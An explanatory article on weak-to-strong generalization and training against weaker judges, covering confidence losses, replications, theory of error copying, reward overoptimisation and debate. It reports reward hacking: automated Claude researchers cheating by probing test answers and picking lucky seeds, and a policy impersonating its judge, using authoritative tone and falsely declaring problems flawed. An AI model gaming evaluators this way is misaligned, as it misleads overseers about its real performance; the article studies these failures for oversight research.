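With the confidence loss, students agreed with their supervisors less often than under plain fine-tuning, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a handful of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, which on yes-or-no questions can happen only if the student corrects more of the supervisor's errors than it copies. Students also lost less accuracy late in training. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using the correct answers to choose when to stop training, rather than stopping at the best match to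 the weak labels, added about 0.15 to PGR under plain fine-tuning but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels. In the test that put the weak label into every prompt, it raised the average PGR from almost zero to 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the unaltered tasks. Results varied so much between tasks that this gain could easily be noise.

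### Smaller steps and other remedies

Bootstrapping was the most successful method for chess. Students had done well when the gap to their supervisor was small, so Burns and colleagues replaced one large gap with several small ones. The weakest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for a third, larger still. The third model then labelled puzzles for the final student. PGR improved, most for the largest students. In early tests, bootstrapping gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on the preference task, where PGR had not been falling as the gap grew.

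Burns and colleagues improved results on the preference task by training the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses before showing it any weak labels. They didn't tell it which responses people had preferred. This added about 0.1 to 0.2 to PGR, and combining it with stopping at the best moment brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. Some of the responses came from people or from stronger models, so the student may have learned a little about what a good answer looks like from the text alone.

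Most of the other ideas they tried did not help. Several were standard ways of stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as limiting how far its parameters can move. They also tried training only on the labels in which the supervisor was most confident, which helped when the labels were very poor (around 60% accurate) but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

### Replications with open models

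Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat these experiments exactly, because the models and the preference data were private. EleutherAI ran a version with public models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It used the same language datasets plus a few others, 25 in all. On four of them, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling were all nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. PGR was above zero on the other 21.

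In its replication, EleutherAI measured performance by how often a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example, so its PGR values are not directly comparable with the originals. It also used the confidence loss by default. EleutherAI found that students reliably beat their supervisors, but didn't report how often the students repeated their supervisors' errors.

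EleutherAI's results weakened the case for the confidence loss. It beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the gains were small and uneven, and the effect was not significant in either of two statistical tests (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's earlier result. EleutherAI estimated that Llama 3 8B would fall on OpenAI's charts at about one sixty-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size. In that range, the confidence loss had made little difference for OpenAI either.

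Other work with small models is consistent with this. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports that the confidence loss, with a smaller α of 0.2, helped only slightly with GPT-2 series models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used the confidence loss with newer, more capable open models and found that students gained more on tasks where their predictions were less similar to their supervisors'. Since similarity depended mostly on the task, something else about those tasks may explain part of the difference.

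EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the improved labels. Even a copy that reproduced those labels perfectly should have done no worse than the first student. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve performance. Discarding the labels that conflicted most with patterns in the strong model's internal activity did not either. EleutherAI suggests that plain fine-tuning may already bring out nearly all the knowledge that a model of this size has about these tasks.

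### Anthropic's automated search

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger improvement. It had given the problem to nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6, which devised training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The weak supervisor was again the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, and the strong student was a 4-billion-parameter model from the later Qwen3 series.

Anthropic's announcement describes the weak model as a teacher that demonstrates what it considers ideal outputs. In the full account, Wen and colleagues explain that it supplied labels instead. In the main experiment, these labels marked which of two chat responses was better, much as in OpenAI's preference task. The experiment also used PGR to measure success, as OpenAI's had.

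Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The automated researchers then reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of work across the nine copies and cost about $18,000.

Neither account reports how often the student agreed with its supervisor, but a PGR so close to 1 means the student can't have copied many of its supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor were 60% accurate and the ceiling model 90%, a PGR of 0.97 would put the student at 89.1%. It would then get only 10.9% of the questions wrong, so it could be repeating at most about a quarter of the supervisor's mistakes, and the ceiling model might make many of the same ones.

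Several of the successful methods take the idea behind the confidence loss further, by using the strong model's own judgement to decide which labels to trust. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of question and combines this with what the strong model believed before any fine-tuning. Suppose the supervisor prefers response A, but the strong model gives A only a 30% chance of being better. Suppose also that on questions like this, the supervisor picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

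(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.43

The new label therefore leans toward B, and the student trains on that instead of on the supervisor's choice.

The 0.97 figure probably overstates how well the best method would do on new questions. The automated researchers could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set "essentially" a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. By contrast, Burns and colleagues held out GPT-4 and about half of their language datasets while developing their methods.

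Some of the automated researchers also cheated. They trained many copies of a model with different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. They also worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor altogether. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. These entries show that a student can get a high PGR without learning anything from its supervisor.

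Tests on other kinds of question are more informative. Anthropic applied the two best methods from the chat task to judging maths solutions and code, allowing only their settings to change. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code than for maths.

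Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using its own training systems and data about which chat responses were more helpful. The gain was half a point, within the noise. The announcement says this was the most effective method, but the full account identifies it as the relabelling method, which had a PGR of 0.78. If the full account is right, the method that reached a PGR of 0.97 has not been tested on a production model.

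Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's own preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They had asked the model only for a one-word choice between A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have elicited more of its knowledge. So far, the method has corrected a weak supervisor's labels only where the strong model's preferences were already clear enough to compete with them.

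## Why do strong students copy some errors and correct others?

A strong student tends to correct a mistake when copying it would mean treating very similar inputs differently, and to copy mistakes that follow a pattern it can easily learn. Several groups have proved versions of this idea, and Burns and colleagues tested it with artificial supervisors whose errors they designed. The same reasoning suggests that students will correct fewer errors as they get better at predicting their supervisors' labels.

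### When copying one mistake means making several

Lang and colleagues study supervisors that label some inputs and abstain on others, and try to explain two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the supervisor on the inputs the supervisor labelled. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on the kinds of input the supervisor left unlabelled, despite never training on them.

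The main example is a crude rule for judging film reviews. The rule calls a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly by giving those two words large weights and ignoring the rest. It then repeats all the rule's mistakes and can only guess when neither word appears. The rule is harder to copy for a student that works from a pretrained model's representation of the whole review, because reviews with similar meanings have similar representations whichever adjective they use.

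Suppose five paraphrases of the same favourable review differ only in their wording. Four call the film "incredible" and the fifth calls it "deliciously horrible", so the rule gets the fifth one wrong. The student has three obvious options:

| Student's answers | Disagreements with the rule | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the rule on all five | 0 | 1 |
| "Positive" for all five | 1 | 0 |
| "Negative" for all five | 4 | 5 |

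If the weak supervisor's rule mislabels one of five paraphrases of a positive example, copying the mistake fits the weak labels best, but it requires the student to answer that paraphrase differently from the other four. If the student can't easily do that, its best option is to label all five positive, which corrects the mistake. If the rule instead mislabels three of the five, the best consistent answer is negative, so the student copies three mistakes and adds two of its own.

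Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound. They give each input a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases, and call a student robust on an input if it gives the neighbours the same answer. They also require expansion, which means that the correctly labelled inputs have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. A number c sets how many are enough for any sizeable group of correctly labelled inputs that the student might get right robustly. If the group contains half of the correctly labelled inputs, for example, its neighbours must include more than a fraction c/2 of the wrongly labelled ones.

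Now take all the labelled inputs with the same true answer, and let α be the supervisor's error rate on them, which must be below one half. For a student that is robust on every input,

student's error rate ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

In the example, α is 0.2 and c is about 1. A student that always answers "positive" disagrees with one label in five, so the bound on its error rate is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, half the supervisor's error rate. The student's actual error rate is zero. Without the neighbours, we could only show that the student's error rate is at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

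The bound gains a term that grows with the share of inputs on which the student is not robust. The theorem also requires the student to fit the labels fairly well and to be robust on most inputs. A student that copied the rule exactly would fail the robustness requirement, because it would answer paraphrases differently.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on real film reviews, with a simple classifier on top of a pretrained text model. Among the negative reviews that the rule labelled, the rule was wrong on 11% and the student on 4%. Among the positive reviews it labelled, the rule was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%, so the student did not improve on the rule. The theory distinguished the two cases. Estimated expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, and a tighter version of the bound gave error rates of at most 5% and 37%. The student also did much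 better than guessing on reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

This test used one dataset and a very simple student, and the expansion figures are estimates because finding the worst case exactly is impractical. But under the theory, a mistake should survive when similar inputs share it. If the rule mislabelled every favourable review of a horror film, paraphrases of those reviews would have the wrong label too. The student could then copy the mistake and still label similar inputs consistently.

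### Scattered and systematic errors

Burns and colleagues examined this in an appendix by varying the kind of mistake the supervisor made. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a GPT-4-family model's internal representations of science questions, each of which is a long list of numbers. The supervisor could use only the first part of each list, while the student could use more of it, which guaranteed that the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly.

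The students improved little on these supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. Random errors did little harm. Burns and colleagues then combined the two kinds of error by taking a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers and flipping some of its labels at random. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, so it had filtered out the random errors but kept the supervisor's own.

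They also tried artificial errors on the ordinary language tasks. They started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy, but varied which questions had their labels flipped: the longest, the shortest, a random selection, those where the strong ceiling was least confident, or those where it was most confidently correct. The students' results varied widely, although every set of labels was equally accurate.

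Students learned the error on long questions much faster than a real weak model's errors. They often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random flips, but with a real weak model they often improved for a while and then started to learn its mistakes, which is the rise and fall in accuracy seen in the main experiments.

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much a student will improve on it. If a grader mismarks a random 10% of solutions, the student can largely ignore the errors, because most similar solutions are marked correctly. But if the mismarked 10% are all fluent, wrong solutions that the grader marked as correct, the errors follow a pattern that the student can learn.

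### Disagreement limits the gain

A student that answers exactly as its supervisor does can't be more accurate. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on how much disagreement an improvement needs. They measure both error and disagreement by KL divergence, and prove for classification that

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C × √disagreement

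where C is a positive constant. The student's error also can't exceed the supervisor's by more than the same amount. Training on weak labels reduces the disagreement, so it also reduces the room for improvement.

This result allows a student to do better than its supervisor but doesn't promise it. A second theorem does, under stronger assumptions:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

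The student's gain is then at least as large as its disagreement with the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues had proved this for squared error in 2024. For example, suppose the truth is at (0, 0), the supervisor is at (3, 4), and the student can only reach points on the horizontal axis. The closest it can get to the supervisor is (3, 0). In squared distance, the supervisor's error is 25 and the student's is 9. The disagreement between them is 16, which equals the student's gain. The student copied the horizontal part of the supervisor's error but couldn't represent the vertical part.

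The guarantee needs four main assumptions:

- The task is regression, so the models predict numbers instead of choosing categories.
- Training finds the student that minimises reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of student and supervisor in the usual formula. The usual version needs an extra assumption.
- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also one it can learn. This holds when researchers train only a model's last linear layer, but generally not when they fine-tune the whole network.
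- The true function is one that the student can learn.

Yao and colleagues prove another theorem that relaxes the last assumption and allows for a limited number of examples. This theorem adds error terms that shrink as the student's best possible approximation improves and the dataset grows. In their simulations, the gain was close to the disagreement, as the theory predicts.

The guarantee covers a student that has got as close to its supervisor as it can, so the remaining disagreement comes from what it could not copy. This does not imply that students should disagree with their supervisors as much as possible. A badly trained student also disagrees with its supervisor, but not in a useful way. If the student in the drawing could reach every point, it would move to (3, 4) and gain nothing.

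Yao and colleagues saw something like this when they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to pick the less harmful of two responses. Larger students became less accurate as they were trained for more passes through the weak labels. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ended up less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model, which was about 91% accurate.

A student can also copy its supervisor's confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Yao and colleagues prove that a student's calibration error stays close to its supervisor's when their predictions are similar. For yes-or-no questions, if the KL divergence between them is 0.01, their calibration errors differ by at most 10 percentage points. Copying can therefore improve a student's calibration if the supervisor is better calibrated. In these experiments the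 smallest models were well calibrated, so extra training on their labels made the larger students less accurate but better calibrated.

### Drawing out what the student already knows

Much of this theory treats the student's internal representation as fixed, but fine-tuning the whole model changes it. Burns and colleagues measured the change by training a linear classifier on correct labels to predict answers from a strong model's internal activations. Across a set of language tasks, the classifier averaged 72% accuracy when the model had not been fine-tuned and 78% when it had first been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

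Training on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model. The classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers after plain fine-tuning, so the student copied at least some errors on questions where its internal activity contained enough information to do better. However, this isn't a usable weak-to-strong method, because the classifier needed correct labels to extract that information.

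*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how weak labels might draw out such knowledge. The strong model is a small neural network with separate groups of neurons for separate tasks. Each task depends on one direction in the input space. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a smaller subspace that contains this direction but has not identified the direction. The weak model has already learned one task, and the strong model trains on the weak model's scores for inputs drawn mostly from that task's subspace.

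They prove that many of the task's neurons align with the right direction in a number of steps that grows roughly as s^1.5, where s is the dimension of the subspace, and hardly depends on the dimension of the full input space. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a subspace of 128, neurons that started in a favourable position reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, where 1 is perfect. The neurons for the other task kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction.

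This helps explain why a few imperfect labels can show a strong model which task the researchers want. It doesn't explain why the student would correct its supervisor's mistakes on that task, because the weak model's error still limits the accuracy the theorem guarantees. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses the weak model by learning the task while keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the weak model never had.

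In the same paper, fine-tuning on correct labels is slower and can erase the other tasks. But the inputs in that comparison come from the whole space, so the difference isn't due to the labels alone. The proofs assume a two-layer network with idealised random inputs and don't cover training the second layer.

### A student that can predict its supervisor

A student trained by the grader who passes fluent solutions with a wrong sum could learn to judge whether a solution is correct, or to predict whether this grader would accept it. Predicting the grader fits the grader's marks better. Paul Christiano and colleagues raised this problem in their 2022 work on eliciting latent knowledge, which asks how to get a model to report what it knows. They call a model that answers by predicting what a person would say a human simulator. Such a model may mark the solution correct even though it knows the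 sum is wrong.

Burns and colleagues call this concern imitation saliency. Because of it, copying may be harder to avoid with human supervisors than in their experiments. They suspect that, of two students equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the supervisor will generalise worse. They found near-zero PGR when the prompt contained the weak label, which fits this suspicion.

A Bayesian argument leads to the same worry. Suppose the student is choosing between two explanations of its labels. The first is that they are correct answers with random mistakes in 20% of cases, and the second is that they are whatever this particular supervisor would say. The student begins a million times more confident in the first. If it can predict 95% of the supervisor's labels, it needs about 46 labels on average to become equally confident in both. If it can predict only 82%, it needs about 476.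 If it can predict no more than 80%, the second explanation never becomes more likely than the first.

A real network doesn't weigh explanations this neatly, so the numbers only illustrate how much the result depends on the student's ability to predict the supervisor. Similarly, a reader can learn a language from a textbook full of typos because the typos don't fit any rule of grammar or spelling that the reader would consider. The reader learns the language as if most of the typos had been corrected. A reader who knew the typesetter's habits well enough could learn to predict the typos too.

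By this argument, weak-to-strong training should eventually fail if the student is strong enough, the supervisor is weak enough and there are enough labels. This is compatible with the finding that larger students copy fewer errors, because imitating another model exactly can take far more capacity than that model has, much as a computer needs more power than an old games console to emulate it faithfully. Copying could therefore become less common as students grow and then more common again. Burns and colleagues saw no such reversal on the language tasks, even with their largest models, and nobody knows at what scale it would happen, if it happens at all. It could happen sooner for a student whose pretraining data contains a lot of its supervisor's writing.

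One possible remedy is to cap the total influence of the weak labels, so that later labels count for less and less. Treating each label as weak evidence is not enough, because weak evidence adds up. If each label only doubles the odds of an explanation, ten labels raise them about a thousandfold.

### Using weak labels selectively

A more practical way to limit the supervisor's influence is to ignore its labels when the student already knows the answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains the strong model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. (This is a different Lang from the one behind the theory of neighbours.) If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. Like the theory of neighbours, this adjustment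 relies on similar inputs usually having the same answer.

The student was the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-14B, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen-1.8B. The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR) on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA). The middle column shows the best of five existing alternatives, including the confidence loss.

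| Supervisor and task | Plain fine-tuning | Best alternative | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Selective training did best in all six comparisons, though its lead on BoolQ with the stronger supervisor was tiny. But unlike plain fine-tuning, it also used correct labels from ARC, another set of science questions, to teach the strong model to recognize when it knows an answer. In a control experiment with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, the student trained on the ARC labels but still used every weak label. Its PGR was 0.64 on SciQ, 0.33 on BoolQ and 0.30 on CosmosQA. The ARC training alone therefore accounts for about three-quarters of selective training's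 gain over plain fine-tuning on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA.

Adjusting the weak labels toward those of similar questions, without any selection, raised PGR to 0.63 on SciQ and 0.31 on BoolQ but made no difference on CosmosQA. This would roughly fit the theory of neighbours if the supervisor's mistakes were more scattered on SciQ and BoolQ than on CosmosQA, but the paper didn't test that explanation.

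How far selective training can go depends on whether the student's estimate of its own knowledge carries over to new kinds of question. One measure of this is how often the estimate ranks a question the student can answer above one it can't, where guessing would score 50%. After training only on ARC, the estimate scored 89% on SciQ and about 80% on CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 48%, no better than chance, compared with 69% when the student had trained on maths problems with correct answers supplied.

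## What happens under reinforcement learning against a weaker judge?

A policy trained against a weaker judge can become better than the judge at the task, then get worse as it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Google DeepMind found this pattern in August 2026, in the closest direct test so far. OpenAI researchers had seen a similar rise and fall with reward models in 2022. In a study with human evaluators, training made wrong answers more convincing but barely improved accuracy.

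### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers need a trusted measure of quality to tell when a rising score stops meaning better answers, and collecting enough human judgements for that is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treating its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The gold model compared pairs of responses to written instructions, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then used a smaller model's score as the proxy reward and used the gold model only to check the results.

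The researchers optimised the proxy reward in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy reward, which leaves the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning updates the policy to increase the proxy reward. Both methods move the outputs away from what the starting policy would usually produce, and the KL divergence from the starting policy measures how far. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For reinforcement learning, the researchers measured it during training.

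They wrote d for the square root of this KL divergence and found that two formulas described the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data and are unrelated to the α and β of earlier sections. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off.

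Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain is in standard deviations of the gold reward.

| Responses to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 10 responses gives most of the available gain, and choosing from 150 gives all of it. Choosing from 60,000 loses a third of that gain, even though the chosen responses have higher proxy rewards than those chosen from smaller sets.

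The best-of-n curve always peaks at half the value of d at which the whole gain disappears. The reinforcement learning curve peaks earlier, at about 37% of the value of d at which its whole gain disappears, or about 14% of the KL divergence at that point. If the formula holds that far, most of the movement from the starting policy to the point where the gain is gone makes the policy worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is probably wrong near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

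The gold reward curves can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse as its score climbs. Random noise alone isn't enough. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. Choosing responses with high proxy rewards then selects equally for high gold reward and high noise, so the gold reward still rises, but only half as fast as the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's poor extrapolation to unfamiliar responses.

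Under reinforcement learning, true reward peaked at a higher KL divergence when the reward model was larger. As the reward model's size increased, α hardly changed but β shrank, and the position of the peak is very sensitive to β. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing, whatever their size.

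The formula also suggests that fresh labels help. If developers cover the same distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each round, the predicted gain rises by β × d × log k. This prediction assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left testing the prediction to future work.

### A larger policy against the same reward model

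In the experiment closest to weak-to-strong training, Gao and colleagues paired the same 12-million-parameter reward model with two larger policies. One policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the other had 6 billion, 100 and 500 times as many as the reward model.

The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same, although the larger policy might be expected to exploit the reward model sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

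Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are too few to rule out a trend. Researchers still disagree about whether a wider gap between the policy and the judge makes exploitation worse. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that can.

Their setup also differs from weak-to-strong training because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The small reward models erred only because of their size and limited data. A reward model trained by a weak supervisor would have those problems and also learn from wrong labels.

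### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gain depends on the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one:

achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed.

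They derive this from a simple model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of N such draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average when N is large. A KL divergence of K makes the policy about as selective as choosing the best of e^K responses, which limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. But M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and, in this model, provide no information about any others. Raising K far above log M therefore brings no further improvement and risks overoptimisation.

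By this rule, more data helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its choices, then used the proxies to select among responses from a 4-billion-parameter policy. With each proxy at its best amount of optimisation, √log M fitted the gain with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. A plain logarithm of M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. The data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or to its square root.

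The rule describes how high the peak is, but not how steeply quality falls after it. Aouad and colleagues also applied best-of-n sampling and the exponential formula for the KL-regularised optimum to a fixed pool of 8,192 responses for each prompt, rather than training a policy. Their test therefore did not cover any new kind of persuasive mistake that a policy might develop during training.

### A Gemini policy and a weaker judge

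In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. They used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and did not change it during training. The problems were similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition.

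The policy reasoned privately and then wrote out a solution. The judge saw the problem and the written solution, but not the correct answer, and gave eight independent verdicts. The reward was the share of verdicts in the policy's favour, so six out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to measure accuracy and to train the strong ceiling, a comparison model rewarded only for correct final answers.

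The judge itself solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy's accuracy began slightly below that level and passed it after a little training. With further training, the policy's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined.

The judge's verdicts also became less informative. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

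TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP (false positives) is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN (false negatives) is the number of right ones it rejects. Perfect verdicts give an MCC of 1, and verdicts unrelated to the truth give 0.

Suppose 70 of a policy's 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones, giving an MCC of 0.61. The policy then learns a more persuasive style without becoming more accurate, and the judge accepts 69 of the right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.93, but the MCC falls to 0.33. The judge's accuracy falls only from 84% to 75%, partly because it would score 70% by accepting everything.

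The policy's tricks were cruder than writing a fluent solution with a wrong sum in it. By 30% of the way through training, it inserted comments impersonating the judge or an opponent about 90% of the time, and by 60% it almost always did. It also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and declared problems to be flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

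A filter or a better prompt could perhaps block the impersonation, but this might not solve the problem, because the policy had other tricks and Kenton and colleagues don't report how much each contributed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single policy learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried.

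Two of those setups were meant to make the judge's task easier. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, but the policy exploited this judge faster. In the other, the policy had to write short, numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly.

What the policy learned about the judge also carried over well to new problems. The model trained on correct answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference was small for the model trained against the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable training problems could affect a policy's behaviour on many others.

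### How far the policy got beyond its judge

Kenton and colleagues compared training against the judge alone with debate, in which a second player criticises each solution before the judge votes. They report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, measured from the peak of the judge-only runs. PGR is usually measured from the weak supervisor's performance, so the last column below starts from the judge's own 66.7%. Kenton and colleagues do not report the values in that column, which are calculated from their published accuracies.

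| Source of reward | Peak validation accuracy | Gap recovered, from the judge-only peak | PGR, from the judge's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 0% | 56% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | 45% | 76% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 100% | 100% |

For the judge alone, for example, the calculation is (72.6 − 66.7) / (77.3 − 66.7) = 0.56. So even without debate, the policy closed more than half the gap between its weak judge and the ceiling before exploitation lowered its accuracy.

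These figures make the results look somewhat better than they are, because finding the peak requires knowing the correct answers, as did choosing the best moment to stop in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

There were also few runs: three with the judge alone, four with debate and one with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence.

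### Adding an opponent

In the debate runs, the same policy wrote a solution as "Alice" and then, as "Bob", read the solution and wrote a critique. The judge saw both before voting. Alice's reward was r, the share of the votes Alice received, and Bob's was 1 − r.

In the picture problem, Bob could point out that 5, 8 and 28 make 41, not 31. The judge would then need to check only one sum instead of finding the mistake alone. A trick that works on an unaided judge should earn less reward when a capable opponent gains by exposing it. The debate only serves to improve the reward during training, so when developers use the model, they would keep Alice's first answer and discard the rest.

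Accuracy under debate took longer to peak but then stayed near that level instead of falling, and the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the extra two percentage points, because a developer usually can't tell when to stop training. Alice no longer used the tricks seen in the judge-only runs, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

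Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. It had standard instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because it lost reward by conceding. Some of its critiques identified steps that Alice had really skipped, while others were quibbles over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also describe Bob using bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a solution for a "catastrophic" flaw.

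Rewards could override bad instructions as well as good ones. When Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak. They suspect solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

Debate worked only with a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In early experiments without one, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward longer text. Accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, right and wrong solutions earn Alice almost the same reward, so she has little to learn from.

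Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward when players exceeded them. All three limits kept training stable, but they may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. The researchers conclude that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless something restrains them.

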